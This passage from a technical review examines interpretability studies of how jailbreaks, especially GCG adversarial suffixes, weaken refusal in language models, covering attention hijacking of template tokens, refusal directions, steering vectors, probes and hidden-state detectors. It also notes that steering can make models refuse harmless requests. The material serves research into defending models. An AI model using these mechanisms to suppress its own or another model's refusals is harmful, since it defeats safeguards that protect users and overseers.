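If the suffix had also stopped the model from registering the harm, the position would be 100%. An observer could hardly tell that case from one in which the model still registers the harm at full strength.

The problem is most serious in the final layer, where Lin and colleagues took their measurements, because the state there directly determines the first word of the reply. Their plots are still evidence that successful suffixes weaken refusal on the Llama 2 models, but only weak evidence that the suffixes keep those models from registering the query as harmful.

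The circularity may be less severe in earlier layers. On Llama-2, states at the last template token did not group by refusal until the later layers. If Vicuna, which is fine-tuned from Llama, behaves the same way, this might explain how Zou, Phan and colleagues could still detect harm at that token. Otherwise their result is hard to reconcile with that of Zhao and colleagues, who found that accepted harmful queries were closer to the harmless ones at the same token.

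### What probes and vocabulary readings add

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws the opposite conclusion from similar measurements and argues that jailbreaks work by misleading the model about whether a query is harmful. The researchers studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. They used GPT-4 to turn harmful AdvBench prompts into safe ones with similar wording, for example by changing "steal" to "protect" in a request about personal information. They then trained three kinds of probe (simple classifiers) to separate the harmful prompts from the safe ones at each layer, using the hidden state at the prompt's last token.

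On Llama-2-7B, all three probes approached 99% accuracy from about layer 10 onwards. They labelled most types of successful jailbreak as safe in roughly the first ten layers. In the last ten or so layers, they still labelled attacks that hide the request in nested stories or coding tasks as safe, but by the final layers they labelled prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN as harmful.

The early-layer results are weak evidence, because the probes were less accurate there even on plain prompts. In the late layers, the probes still classified the PAIR and AutoDAN prompts as harmful, even though these prompts had succeeded in getting harmful replies from the model. A single reading of the hidden state before the first word of the reply cannot show how this happened, because the model may begin to refuse and then comply.

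He and colleagues also translated hidden states into words with a method called the logit lens. It multiplies a state from any layer by the matrix that normally converts the final state into scores for the next token:

scores = xᵀW

The highest-scoring tokens at a given layer show what the model would probably write if it stopped there. In Llama-2-7B, plain safe prompts produced words such as "Sure" from about layer 18, and harmful prompts produced words of refusal. In an example with a GCG suffix, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the top five tokens, but "Sure" had a much higher probability in the last few layers. The suffix left the tendency to refuse in place but created a stronger tendency to agree.

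The researchers applied the same method to the directions the probes had learned. Two of the three probes gave "Sure" and "certain" on the safe side and "cannot" on the harmful side. These words begin an answer or a refusal, and none of them is about danger or crime. The researchers take the result as confirmation that the directions represent safety, but it fits the circularity argument better, since it suggests the probes learned whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

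The third probe, a linear one, was slightly more accurate than the others but produced mostly meaningless words. It may rely on something besides the upcoming reply, which the logit lens would be poorly suited to identify. The lens can translate a state only into possible next tokens, so the state may still contain information about harm even when no words about harm appear.

He et al. also found, in support of their view, that the more a jailbreak led the probes to misclassify harmful queries, the more it changed the activity of model components that promote agreement or refusal. But they chose these components by how strongly each one promoted particular words, and they took those words from the probes' own directions. Since a hidden state is the sum of the components' outputs, some of this correlation is built into the method.

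### Harm features and refusal features

A more detailed way to separate harm from refusal is to break each hidden state into many smaller parts. Yeo and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a state x as

x ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where b is a constant vector, each f is a fixed direction called a feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. There are far more features than coordinates (32 times as many for Gemma and 8 times for Llama), but training penalises active features, so only a few are active on any given token. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as bombs or apologies.

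For each harmful query, the researchers kept the ten features in each layer that were most closely aligned with the refusal direction. From these they selected the 20 with the largest estimated effect on whether the reply would start with a refusal. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful query. They called the features that appeared in every category refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the rest, which varied between categories, harm features.

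They then tested whether the harm features help cause refusal. Strongly suppressing them reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. In a request to build a bomb, for example, a harm feature could become active at the word "bomb" and activate refusal features at the closing template tokens, where those features are strongest. This agrees with the order Zhao and colleagues found, with harm represented at the end of the instruction and refusal later.

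To see how jailbreaks interfere with this process, Yeo and colleagues studied harmful requests reworded to appear innocent. GPT-4o rewrote each one in plainly harmful terms, and they kept only the rewritten requests that the model refused. The table shows how much less active the features were in the innocent-looking version:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, successful jailbreaks | 73% | 40% |
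| Harm features, successful jailbreaks | 49% | 10% |
| Refusal features, failed jailbreaks | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, failed jailbreaks | 30% | 5% |

On Llama, successful jailbreaks mainly reduced the activity of the refusal features. On Gemma, they also halved the activity of the harm features, mostly at the closing template tokens. But harm feature activity fell by 30% even in Gemma's failed jailbreaks, so a moderate drop is evidently not enough to prevent refusal.

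GCG did not work on either model, so the researchers used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word that framed the request as fiction caused most of the fall, and suppressing the harm features after that word had much less additional effect. The harm features at the query's tokens could not have changed, so the word seems to have weakened their link to refusal.

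This evidence transfers only partly to GCG, because calling a request fictional changes what the user appears to want, while adding a gibberish suffix does not. The labels are also less certain than they sound. The researchers called a feature a "harm feature" if it mattered for some categories and not others, and they considered only features close to the refusal direction. If the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, as Zhao and colleagues found on Llama-2, this search would have missed many of the features that represent harm.

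Another of their tests is only weak evidence that Llama registers harm even in successful jailbreaks. They trained a probe on the full hidden states of plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then applied it to reworded harmful requests that the model had answered. It labelled about 97% of them harmful, but a probe trained on randomly chosen features labelled about 99% harmful. Both probes may therefore label almost any unfamiliar prompt harmful.

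Much of the disagreement between these studies is about what to call the signal at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues call it refusal, while He and colleagues call it harmfulness. The reversed-question experiment supports calling it refusal. The studies agree more on how types of attack differ. Attacks that reword a request or embed it in a story can make the model register it as less harmful. GCG suffixes leave the request intact, and their more consistent effect is to weaken refusal.

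### Reasoning models

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can measure its hidden states just before the reasoning and again just before the final answer. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) compared these two points in GPT-OSS-20B and two DeepSeek models, one built on Llama 3 8B and the other on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of benign and harmful prompts. A lower value means the two kinds of prompt are easier to tell apart.

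In the deeper layers, the similarity was much lower before the answer than before the reasoning. PCA plots showed the same pattern, with the two groups only weakly separated before the reasoning. The researchers suggest this happens because training rewards safe final answers but not safe reasoning.

Harmful and harmless queries may also separate strongly just before the final answer because the model has already decided to refuse the harmful ones. A reasoning model may begin its reasoning in much the same way for any prompt, but its final answer starts differently depending on whether it refuses. By then the hidden state can also draw on the written reasoning, in which the model may already have called the request harmful. Weak separation before the reasoning therefore does not show that the model has failed to register harm.

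The reasoning text supports this caution. Zhou and colleagues counted how often a model wrote a sentence in its reasoning that identified the query's harmful intent as a reason to refuse or change course. Without an attack, GPT-OSS-20B wrote such a sentence for 99% of the harmful queries in one benchmark, even though its hidden states separated benign and harmful prompts only weakly before the reasoning began. The DeepSeek model based on Llama did so for only 49.8%.

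Instead of suffixes, the researchers tested an attack that forces the model's reasoning to begin with chosen text. It usually made the reasoning unsafe more often than the answer. On a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3 8B, the share of reasoning with such a sentence fell from 90.7% to 53.4%, while the share of safe answers fell only from 99.4% to 87.9%. In these models, the harmful and harmless anchors barely separate at the last template token, so plotting suffixed queries there could reveal little about whether the suffix had changed how the model registers harm.

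## What interventions inside the model show

Most of the evidence so far comes from observing hidden states that a suffix has changed. A suffix changes many things at once, so observation can't show which change makes the model comply. If a suffix lowered two coordinates of a hidden state from 10 to 0, and only the second affected refusal, a plot of either coordinate would separate successful attacks from refused queries equally well. To find out which one matters, a researcher has to change one coordinate directly, keep the prompt the same and see whether the reply changes.

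### Steering, knockout and patching

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the hidden states while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the change. Arditi and colleagues used steering to make models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction. They also removed the direction to stop refusals, which hardly changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the loss of refusal was not a side effect of general damage.

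Attention knockout blocks the flow of information between chosen tokens. In each attention head, token i has a score sᵢⱼ for every token j up to and including itself. The head turns these scores into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to combine information from the tokens:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

output at i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ uⱼ

Here uⱼ is a vector that the head computes from token j's hidden state. To knock out the connection from j to i, researchers set wᵢⱼ to 0, usually by leaving sᵢⱼ out of the calculation. The remaining weights then grow so that the total is still 1. For example, if 70% of a token's attention is on the suffix, 20% on the query and 10% on the rest of the prompt, knocking out the suffix leaves 67% on the query and 33% on the rest. If the reply changes, the cause could be the loss of the suffix or the more than tripled weight on the query.

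Activation patching copies some of a model's hidden states from one prompt into its processing of another. If copying the states at a few tokens from a refused prompt into an answered one makes the model refuse, those states are enough to cause refusal. A larger patch is more likely to change the reply but locates the cause less precisely. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used 160 pairs of adversarial and benign prompts on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and patched one, three or six tokens at a time in either one layer or three.

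### Eight heads that write to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen 1.8B Chat through which their suffix suppressed refusal. A hidden state is a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLPs, so its projection onto the refusal direction is the sum of the contributions' projections. They projected each contribution and selected the eight heads that added most to the total projection on harmful queries.

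With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed far less to the refusal direction at the last token than with no suffix or random suffixes. They attended mainly to the query when the suffix was random, but much of their attention moved to the suffix when it was adversarial.

This suggests that the heads normally carry information about the harmful request to the end of the prompt, and that the suffix draws their attention elsewhere. But the researchers only observed the change in attention and did not reverse it to see whether refusal returned. They also chose the eight heads by their behaviour on queries without a suffix, so they would have missed a head that does little on those queries but subtracts from the refusal direction when a suffix is present.

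### Cutting the suffix off from the template tokens

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the role of attention in 2025 by intervening on successful GCG attacks. They used the 1,200 suffixes and 741 instructions for Gemma2-2B described earlier and ran checks on two other models. When they blocked the closing template tokens, which come just before the reply, from attending to the suffix, the attacks failed even though the suffix was still in the prompt.

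Part of this result follows from how the model works. Only the closing template tokens come after the suffix, so if the knockout covers every layer, nothing from the suffix can reach the last template token, where the reply starts. The model would then compute its first word almost as it does for the query alone, apart from a shift in token positions. If it normally refuses the query, that word would begin a refusal.

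Later in the reply, each new word can attend directly to the suffix, so the model could have begun to refuse and then complied. The attacks failed, so this direct attention was not enough. GCG suffixes evidently depend on influencing the template tokens before the reply begins, which is why the researchers call the mechanism shallow.

They also ran the opposite test, using patching to copy the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into 300 failed ones. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Together with the knockout, this shows that the attacks need this route and that what passes along it is usually enough for them to succeed.

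Here too, the start of the reply is close to guaranteed if the patch covers every layer. The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so they start from the same vectors. If the attention outputs are also the same, then the MLP outputs and the state at every layer are too, and the patched model must produce the same first word as in the successful attack. A harmful answer was not guaranteed, since the later words could still depend on the prompt of the failed attack.

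These experiments show where the suffix has its effect, but not what that effect is. The attack would pass both tests whether the suffix made the template tokens represent the query as harmless, suppressed refusal directly, or made an agreeing first word more likely.

### How much of the template tokens' input comes from the suffix

To measure the suffix's influence on the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Attention weights alone are a poor measure, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still add little if its vector uⱼ is short. The contributions can also partly cancel each other out. One way to write the idea as a share is

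dominance of T = (y_T · y) / (y · y),

where y is the total attention output at a template token and y_T is the part that comes from a group of tokens T, such as the suffix. If every token belongs to exactly one group, the shares add up to 1.

A made-up example with two coordinates compares an ordinary suffix with a dominant one:

| Source | Contribution, ordinary suffix | Share | Contribution, dominant suffix | Share |
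|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (4, 1) | 45% | (1, 0) | 3% |
| Suffix | (3, 2) | 40% | (1, 7) | 85% |
| Rest of the prompt | (1, 1) | 15% | (0, 1) | 12% |
| Total | (8, 4) | 100% | (2, 8) | 100% |

With the ordinary suffix, for example, the query's share is (4 × 8 + 1 × 4) / (8² + 4²) = 36/80, or 45%. The dominant suffix contributes more, and the query contributes less because it receives less attention.

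GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times those of other suffixes, and the query's share almost vanished. The researchers call this effect hijacking. Its strength varied among GCG suffixes, and those that worked on more instructions tended to hijack more strongly.

This would help explain why a suffix made for one query can work on very different ones. If the template tokens receive almost nothing directly from the query, the choice of query matters little. This is consistent with what Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found, that similarity between the original and new queries matters little.

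A correlation between hijacking and success on many instructions could have another cause. A better-optimised suffix, for example, might both attract more attention and promote agreement more strongly. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore weakened the hijacking while the model ran, which at least halved the attack's success and did little harm to the model's usefulness on other tasks. This hijacking seems to contribute to success, although the attacks that still worked may rely on something else or on the remaining hijacking.

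The query can have a small share even when the template tokens contain a fair amount of information about it. The suffix comes after the query, so its tokens can attend to the query and pass on information about it, which the dominance score would credit to the suffix. A classifier might detect even a small direct contribution, which could be how Zou, Phan and colleagues still recognised harmful instructions at the last token in Vicuna-13B.

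The low share also doesn't prevent the model from answering the request, because once the reply has begun, each new word can attend to the query directly.

### Other evidence about attention

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, from 2026, links the effect to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive unusually high attention from later tokens. Punctuation and template tokens are often sinks, and the paper finds that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to be sinks too. Weakening these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, with reductions across several models and methods of making suffixes.

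The paper traces the effect to small changes that the sinks make along the refusal direction. These changes add up over the layers until little of the refusal component remains. This implies that the suffix contributes something that counteracts refusal, as well as drawing attention away from the query.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention also moves away from the harmful request in other types of jailbreak, such as role-play. It found that two existing defences worked better the more they restored attention to the request. It then proposes a defence that sharpens attention by dividing the scores by a temperature below 1:

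wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / T)

Sharpening attention shifts weight towards the tokens that already have the highest scores. If one harmful word scores 3 and four other tokens score 2, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the harmful word's weight from 40% to 65%. But if a suffix token scores 3, while the harmful word and three other tokens score 2, the same change lowers the harmful word's weight from 15% to 9%. This defence should therefore work better against attacks that spread attention thinly over a long prompt than against suffixes whose tokens get very high scores.

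*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* finds that the model most actively builds up refusal at the token just after what the paper calls the semantic anchor. If that token lies within the query, a suffix can't change its state. The suffix could only keep later tokens from using that state, which is what a loss of attention to the query would do.

### What this means for a point on a plot

Most plots use hidden states from the last template token, one of the tokens the suffix dominates. A suffixed query may therefore move on the plot because its hidden state now contains mostly suffix content and much less about the query, even if the model hasn't reinterpreted the query as harmless.

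A suffix could make a harmful query look almost harmless in an anchored plot even though the model still associates the words of the request just as strongly with harm. Suppose the refusal component at the last template token equals the attention weight on the query multiplied by 10 for a harmful query and by 0 for a harmless one. With a weight of 0.8, the harmful query has a refusal component of 8 and the harmless one has 0. If a suffix reduces the weight to 0.1, the harmful query's component falls to 1. The plot would then place it (8 − 1)/8, or about 88%, of the way to the harmless centre, because less of the information about harm has reached the token.

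The suffix could also produce the same position by adding −7 to the refusal component while attention to the query stayed at 0.8. Running harmless queries with the suffix would distinguish the two explanations. Assume that a random suffix has no effect, so that hᵣ is 8 and bᵣ is 0. The comparison introduced earlier then gives

lost attention: (hₐ − hᵣ) − (bₐ − bᵣ) = (1 − 8) − (0 − 0) = −7

fixed push: (hₐ − hᵣ) − (bₐ − bᵣ) = (1 − 8) − (−7 − 0) = 0.

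A suffix might draw the model's attention away from the query, removing a harm signal that harmless queries never had. If it instead adds a fixed push to the hidden state, it should move harmful and harmless queries equally. Arditi and colleagues measured harmless queries only without a suffix, so we can't distinguish these effects from their data, and real suffixes may well have both.

The suffix's dominance might also explain why GCG prompts form their own cluster in some plots. If the suffixes contribute similar content, prompts whose final tokens contain mostly suffix content should be more alike than the original queries. They may still differ from ordinary harmless queries in other respects, so they could form a third cluster.

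The reversed-question test of Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that a model's refusal can change without its answers about harm changing. This could happen, for example, if information is lost at the template tokens. These findings don't rule out that suffixes sometimes change how a model represents harm.

### Subtracting what a jailbreak adds

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested in 2024 whether different jailbreaks work through a shared change in the hidden states. For each type of jailbreak j, they averaged the differences behind their PCA plots to get a jailbreak vector:

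vⱼ = mean of (state with jailbreak j − state without it)

They then selected 20 successful attacks of each type that they had not used to compute the vector, and subtracted a jailbreak vector at every token while the model processed the prompt and wrote its reply. All the vectors, including a random control, had the same length. They used Llama Guard and manual inspection to determine whether each attack still succeeded.

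The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded with steering, averaged across 12 or 13 types of jailbreak. Without steering, every figure would be 100%. The averages for the Italian translation come from the individual results in the paper's appendix.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules that forbid apologies | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
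| Request for a Wikipedia article | 13% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Translation into Italian | 36% | 15% | 4% |
| Random vector | 66% | 57% | 61% |

None of the 760 attacks succeeded after the researchers subtracted the GCG vector, even though most were other types of jailbreak. On Vicuna-13B, vectors from 11 of the 12 other effective types also stopped all 20 GCG attacks, and on Qwen, vectors from all the other types did.

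Adding the vectors to plain harmful queries, instead of subtracting them, made the models comply more often than adding a random vector did. These results show that the average shift caused by a jailbreak affects whether the model refuses, which the PCA plots of the same differences could not establish.

### What the jailbreak vectors have in common

Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component, partly because the cosine similarities between their vectors are mostly around 0.5. In the earlier example, two jailbreaks moved queries by (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (0, 1, −1), so the shared first coordinate disappears. If that coordinate suppressed refusal, subtracting either vector would stop both jailbreaks.

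But a cosine of about 0.5 can arise without any similarity between the jailbreaks themselves, because all the vectors use the same plain queries as their starting point. Place plain harmful queries at (0, 0, 1), one type of jailbreak at (1, 0, 0) and another at (0, 1, 0). The three positions are perpendicular to one another, so the two jailbreaks have nothing in common. Yet their vectors are

(1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, −1)

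(0, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1),

and the cosine between them is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. All that the vectors share is movement away from plain harmful queries.

This shared movement may still matter, because a model that refuses plain harmful queries might comply once the hidden state is far enough from them. That would explain why subtracting almost any jailbreak vector restores refusal, since it moves the state back towards queries that the model nearly always refuses. But different jailbreaks could then move the state away from those queries for quite different reasons, so the cosines are weak evidence of a common mechanism.

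The Italian translation hardly works as a jailbreak. It succeeded on only 0.9% of queries with Qwen1.5-14B, yet subtracting its vector reduced the success of other jailbreaks on that model to 4%. A vector can therefore stop attacks even if it comes from a prompt change that rarely works as an attack. On Vicuna-13B, the Italian vector was much less effective than those from successful jailbreaks, and 36% of attacks still succeeded. The successful types therefore probably share something on that model beyond differing from plain English queries.

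### Whether steering only makes the model refuse more

If subtracting a jailbreak vector reduces attack success to 0%, it may have undone what the attack changed, or it may have made the model refuse requests in general. For example, a model might refuse whenever its refusal component exceeds 5, with attacked queries at 3 and harmless ones at 0. Steering that adds 4 to the component moves the attacked queries to 7 and the harmless ones to 4, so the model refuses only the attacked queries. Adding 6 also stops all the attacks, but it makes the model refuse the harmless requests too.

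The random vector leaves this question open because it shows the effect of disrupting the model without showing the effect of raising refusal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the refusal direction. With 5,000 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 1/√5,000, or 0.014.

A lower jailbreak success rate doesn't always mean that the model refused. On Vicuna-13B, the random vector reduced the success of the "distractors" jailbreak to zero, but only because the model replied with a blank line. Without that jailbreak type, the average success rate with the random vector would be 72% instead of 66%. On Qwen, some of the other cases where the random vector appeared to stop a jailbreak were also broken replies. Most jailbreak vectors produced clear refusals, although a few replies became repetitive, including one in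 which Vicuna-13B wrote sentence after sentence about what is illegal.

Ball and colleagues did not test subtracting the jailbreak vectors while the model answers harmless requests. For those requests, they only added their harmfulness direction. Vicuna-13B then refused to suggest online communities about gardening, and Qwen1.5-14B refused to give advice on making a polite request. This shows how easily steering can cause unnecessary refusals, but not whether subtracting the jailbreak vectors would cause them.

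Their results are therefore good evidence that the shift caused by a jailbreak can control refusal, but they don't show whether reversing it restores the model's normal treatment of requests. Other interventions have been tested more strictly. Zou, Phan and colleagues checked that Vicuna-13B still answered most harmless instructions after their intervention, and the mitigation by Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced usefulness only slightly. Both results make it less likely that these interventions worked by making the model refuse more requests in general.

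*PatchBench* (2026) tests whether repairing a model's hidden states after a jailbreak also damages its behaviour on related prompts. It starts from prompts on which that particular model actually gave harmful help, and leaves out vague or borderline replies because they make it hard to tell whether the repair removed anything. A comparable test for suffixes would apply the same steering to successful attacks, to harmless requests, and to harmless requests with the attack suffix added.

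## What classifiers trained on hidden states show

A gap between two clusters in a plot may reflect whether the queries are harmful, whether attacks will succeed, or something incidental, such as how the prompts are phrased. To find out which, researchers can train a classifier on the same hidden states and test it on new prompts. If the gap reflects harm, the classifier should also recognise harmful queries from a new dataset. If it reflects what makes attacks succeed, the classifier should also predict success for a type of attack missing from its training data.

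Most of these classifiers are linear probes, which turn a hidden state x into a probability:

probability = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the vector w and the constant b. The vector w resembles an axis of a plot, but it is fitted to separate the labels and can use every coordinate of the hidden state.

### Predicting whether an attack succeeds

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods, including GCG, to 300 harmful requests. They ran the resulting prompts and the unaltered requests, 10,800 attempts in all, on five open models from 2024. The HarmBench classifier judged which attempts succeeded. They then trained probes to predict success from the hidden state at the prompt's final token, averaged over all layers. They used equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half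 the time.

They tested the probes in two ways. One test used new attempts with familiar attack methods. For the other, they left out one of the most successful methods during training, tested the probe on that method, and repeated this for each of the others. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes and of MLP probes, which are small nonlinear networks:

| Model | Linear, familiar attacks | Linear, held-out attacks | MLP, familiar attacks | MLP, held-out attacks |
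|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 77% | 47% | 75% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 62% | 86% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 64% | 81% | 55% |
| Ministral-8B | 89% | 79% | 87% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 41% | 81% | 51% |

A third kind of probe, a small transformer, scored 70 to 88% on familiar attacks and 48 to 76% on held-out ones.

The accuracy on familiar attacks shows that the hidden state contains information about success before the model writes anything. But a probe could get much of this accuracy by recognising which attack a prompt uses. On Ministral, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and the median attack 26% of the time. If a dataset contained equal numbers of two attacks, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time, a probe that only told them apart would be right 90% of the time. It would not detect what makes an individual attempt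 succeed or fail, and it would be useless on a third attack.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, because their probes were less accurate on held-out attacks. This drop is evidence against a simple signal of success that all attacks share, but measuring it by accuracy may exaggerate it. The held-out tests seem to include all 300 attempts for each attack, most of which failed on most models. With Gemma, no attack succeeded on more than about 35% of requests, so always predicting failure would have been right at least about 65% of the time, more often than any of the probes.

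A probe can be this inaccurate and still contain useful information. Suppose a held-out attack succeeds on 10% of requests. Successful attempts would normally get a score (w · x + b) of 1 and failed ones a score of −1, but the attack's unusual wording adds 5 to both. The scores are now 6 and 4. Because both are positive, the probe predicts success every time and is right only 10% of the time, even though every successful attempt still scores higher than every failed one. Reporting how often a successful attempt outscores a failed one would distinguish this kind of shift from a real lack of information.

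Ministral is the exception, with held-out accuracy of 74 to 79%. Kirch and colleagues point out that it had no safety fine-tuning. Far more attacks also succeeded against it, which allowed a larger balanced dataset. Its test set for familiar attacks had 1,138 attempts, compared with 197 to 498 for the other models. More training data could explain at least part of its better transfer.

The results are less informative about suffixes because the paper numbers the held-out attacks without naming them. The results also do not rule out a shared mechanism. In steering experiments, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery stopped many jailbreaks by subtracting the average shift caused by a different one, so jailbreaks can share an effect that a probe trained to predict success does not isolate. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

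### Changing the states according to a probe

A probe can predict success from a feature that has no influence on the reply. Kirch and colleagues therefore used their probes to change the hidden states while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests from another dataset. For a linear probe, they subtracted a multiple of w from the state at every token. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to subtract. Instead, they repeatedly changed each state h in whatever direction most reduced the probe's error L in predicting a failed jailbreak:

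h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h

The five unmodified models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. The linear probe reduced this to 15.2%, the transformer probe to 12.8% and the MLP probe to 4.8%. Fine-tuning the models for safety on the same data reduced it to 11.8%. Changing the states in the opposite direction made the models comply more often.

The probes had therefore found features that affect compliance, even for requests that contain no attack. This adds to the transfer results because a feature can influence replies without predicting success across attack types. The researchers chose intervention strengths that left scores almost unchanged on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the change in compliance. However, exam questions may not show whether a model has begun to refuse too many ordinary requests.

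Kirch and colleagues also conclude that the features behind jailbreaks are nonlinear, because the MLP probe had the largest effect. This conclusion seems less secure, because the two methods change the states in different ways and the transformer probe, which is also nonlinear, did only slightly better than the linear one. When they used probes trained on one middle layer, in an appendix, the linear probe did best, reducing compliance to 13.2%, compared with 16.2% for the MLP probe and 19.6% for the transformer probe. That test is not directly comparable because they did not require stable MMLU scores, but it shows that the MLP probe's advantage depends on the set-up.

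### When the two groups differ in format

Many plots compare harmful and harmless queries from different datasets, and *False Sense of Security* shows that this can badly mislead a classifier. The 2025 paper trained classifiers on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. It used the final-layer state at the last token, as many plots do. The harmless examples came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two collections of harmful questions.

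The classifiers were right at least 98.8% of the time on new prompts from the same datasets, but only 0.4% to 43.4% of the time on harmful prompts from AdvBench and 0% to 30.5% on those from HarmBench. Results this far below 50% suggest that the classifiers had learned a misleading signal. A likely one is grammar. AdvBench consists of commands, as Alpaca mostly does, so a classifier that had learned to separate questions from commands would label nearly all of AdvBench harmless.

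The researchers tested the role of format on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping its length and grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then asked GPT-4o to paraphrase these harmless versions. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on Alpaca and AdvBench:

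| Model | Original prompts | Harmless versions in the same format | Harmless versions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The classifiers labelled about three quarters or more of the harmless versions as harmful. This fits the PCA plots of all three models, where the two sets of prompts clustered together. Some replacements may have been odd, because GPT-4o was supposed to choose words that looked or sounded like the originals. But odd wording is unlikely to explain the whole result, since accuracy recovered when only the phrasing changed.

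Individual words also misled the classifiers, which labelled as harmful 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, such as one about killing a Python process. A simple word-counting method that used no hidden states separated the original datasets with 84 to 100% accuracy.

A two-coordinate example shows how such errors arise. Let the first coordinate be 10 for questions and 0 for commands, and the second be 3 for harmful queries and 0 for harmless ones. If every harmful query in the training data is a question and every harmless one a command, the groups lie at (10, 3) and (0, 0). The difference of means is (10, 3), and the boundary halfway between them is at

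(10, 3) · x = (10² + 3²) / 2 = 54.5.

The classifier gives a harmless question at (10, 0) a score of 100 and labels it harmful, while it gives a harmful command at (0, 3) a score of 9 and labels it harmless. The model represents harm in this example, but the classifier mostly measures grammar because grammar differs more between the groups.

A plot with its main axis along (10, 3) has the same problem, and it can make a suffix seem to change a query's harmfulness. Suppose that adding gibberish to the end of a harmful question lowers its first coordinate from 10 to 5 and leaves the second, the harm coordinate, at 3. Its score falls from 109 to 59, which places it 46% of the way to the harmless centre, even though its harm coordinate is the same. Lin and colleagues avoided this error by matching the format of their anchors, so their halfway positions need some other explanation. Plots that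 use harmful queries from AdvBench and harmless ones from an unrelated source are more prone to this error.

Even a clean separation of the anchors may have little to do with safety training. *False Sense of Security* compared three of the chat models with their base versions, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers still separated the original datasets with 99.2 to 99.6% accuracy in the base models. In the chat versions, classifiers using only the first layer's hidden states reached 94.2 to 97.9%.

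The three chat models could still recognise harm when the researchers asked them directly whether prompts were safe. They classified 96.5 to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly and made almost no errors on harmless ones. The classifiers had failed to find a signal that the models could use when asked. But the question itself may have strengthened that signal, so these answers don't show how clearly the models represent harm when they simply respond to a request.

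### Detecting harm or detecting gibberish

Successful suffix attacks are easy to detect from hidden states, at least in tests where every prompt with a suffix is harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from their harmfulness score at the last instruction token. They computed the harmful and harmless centres from 100 examples each and flagged any prompt closer to the harmful one. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text. The table gives the accuracy of Latent Guard first and Llama Guard 3 second:

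| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful GCG attacks | 100.0% / 100.0% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100.0% / 97.8% |
| Successful persuasion attacks | 41.6% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Successful jailbreak templates | 100.0% / 76.0% | 100.0% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmful queries answered without an attack | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
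| Harmless queries that the model refused | 100.0% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

Latent Guard had no clear advantage over Llama Guard on GCG attacks. These attacks add a suffix but leave the words of the request intact, so Llama Guard can usually detect the harm from the text. The hidden states helped more with persuasion attacks, which reword the request.

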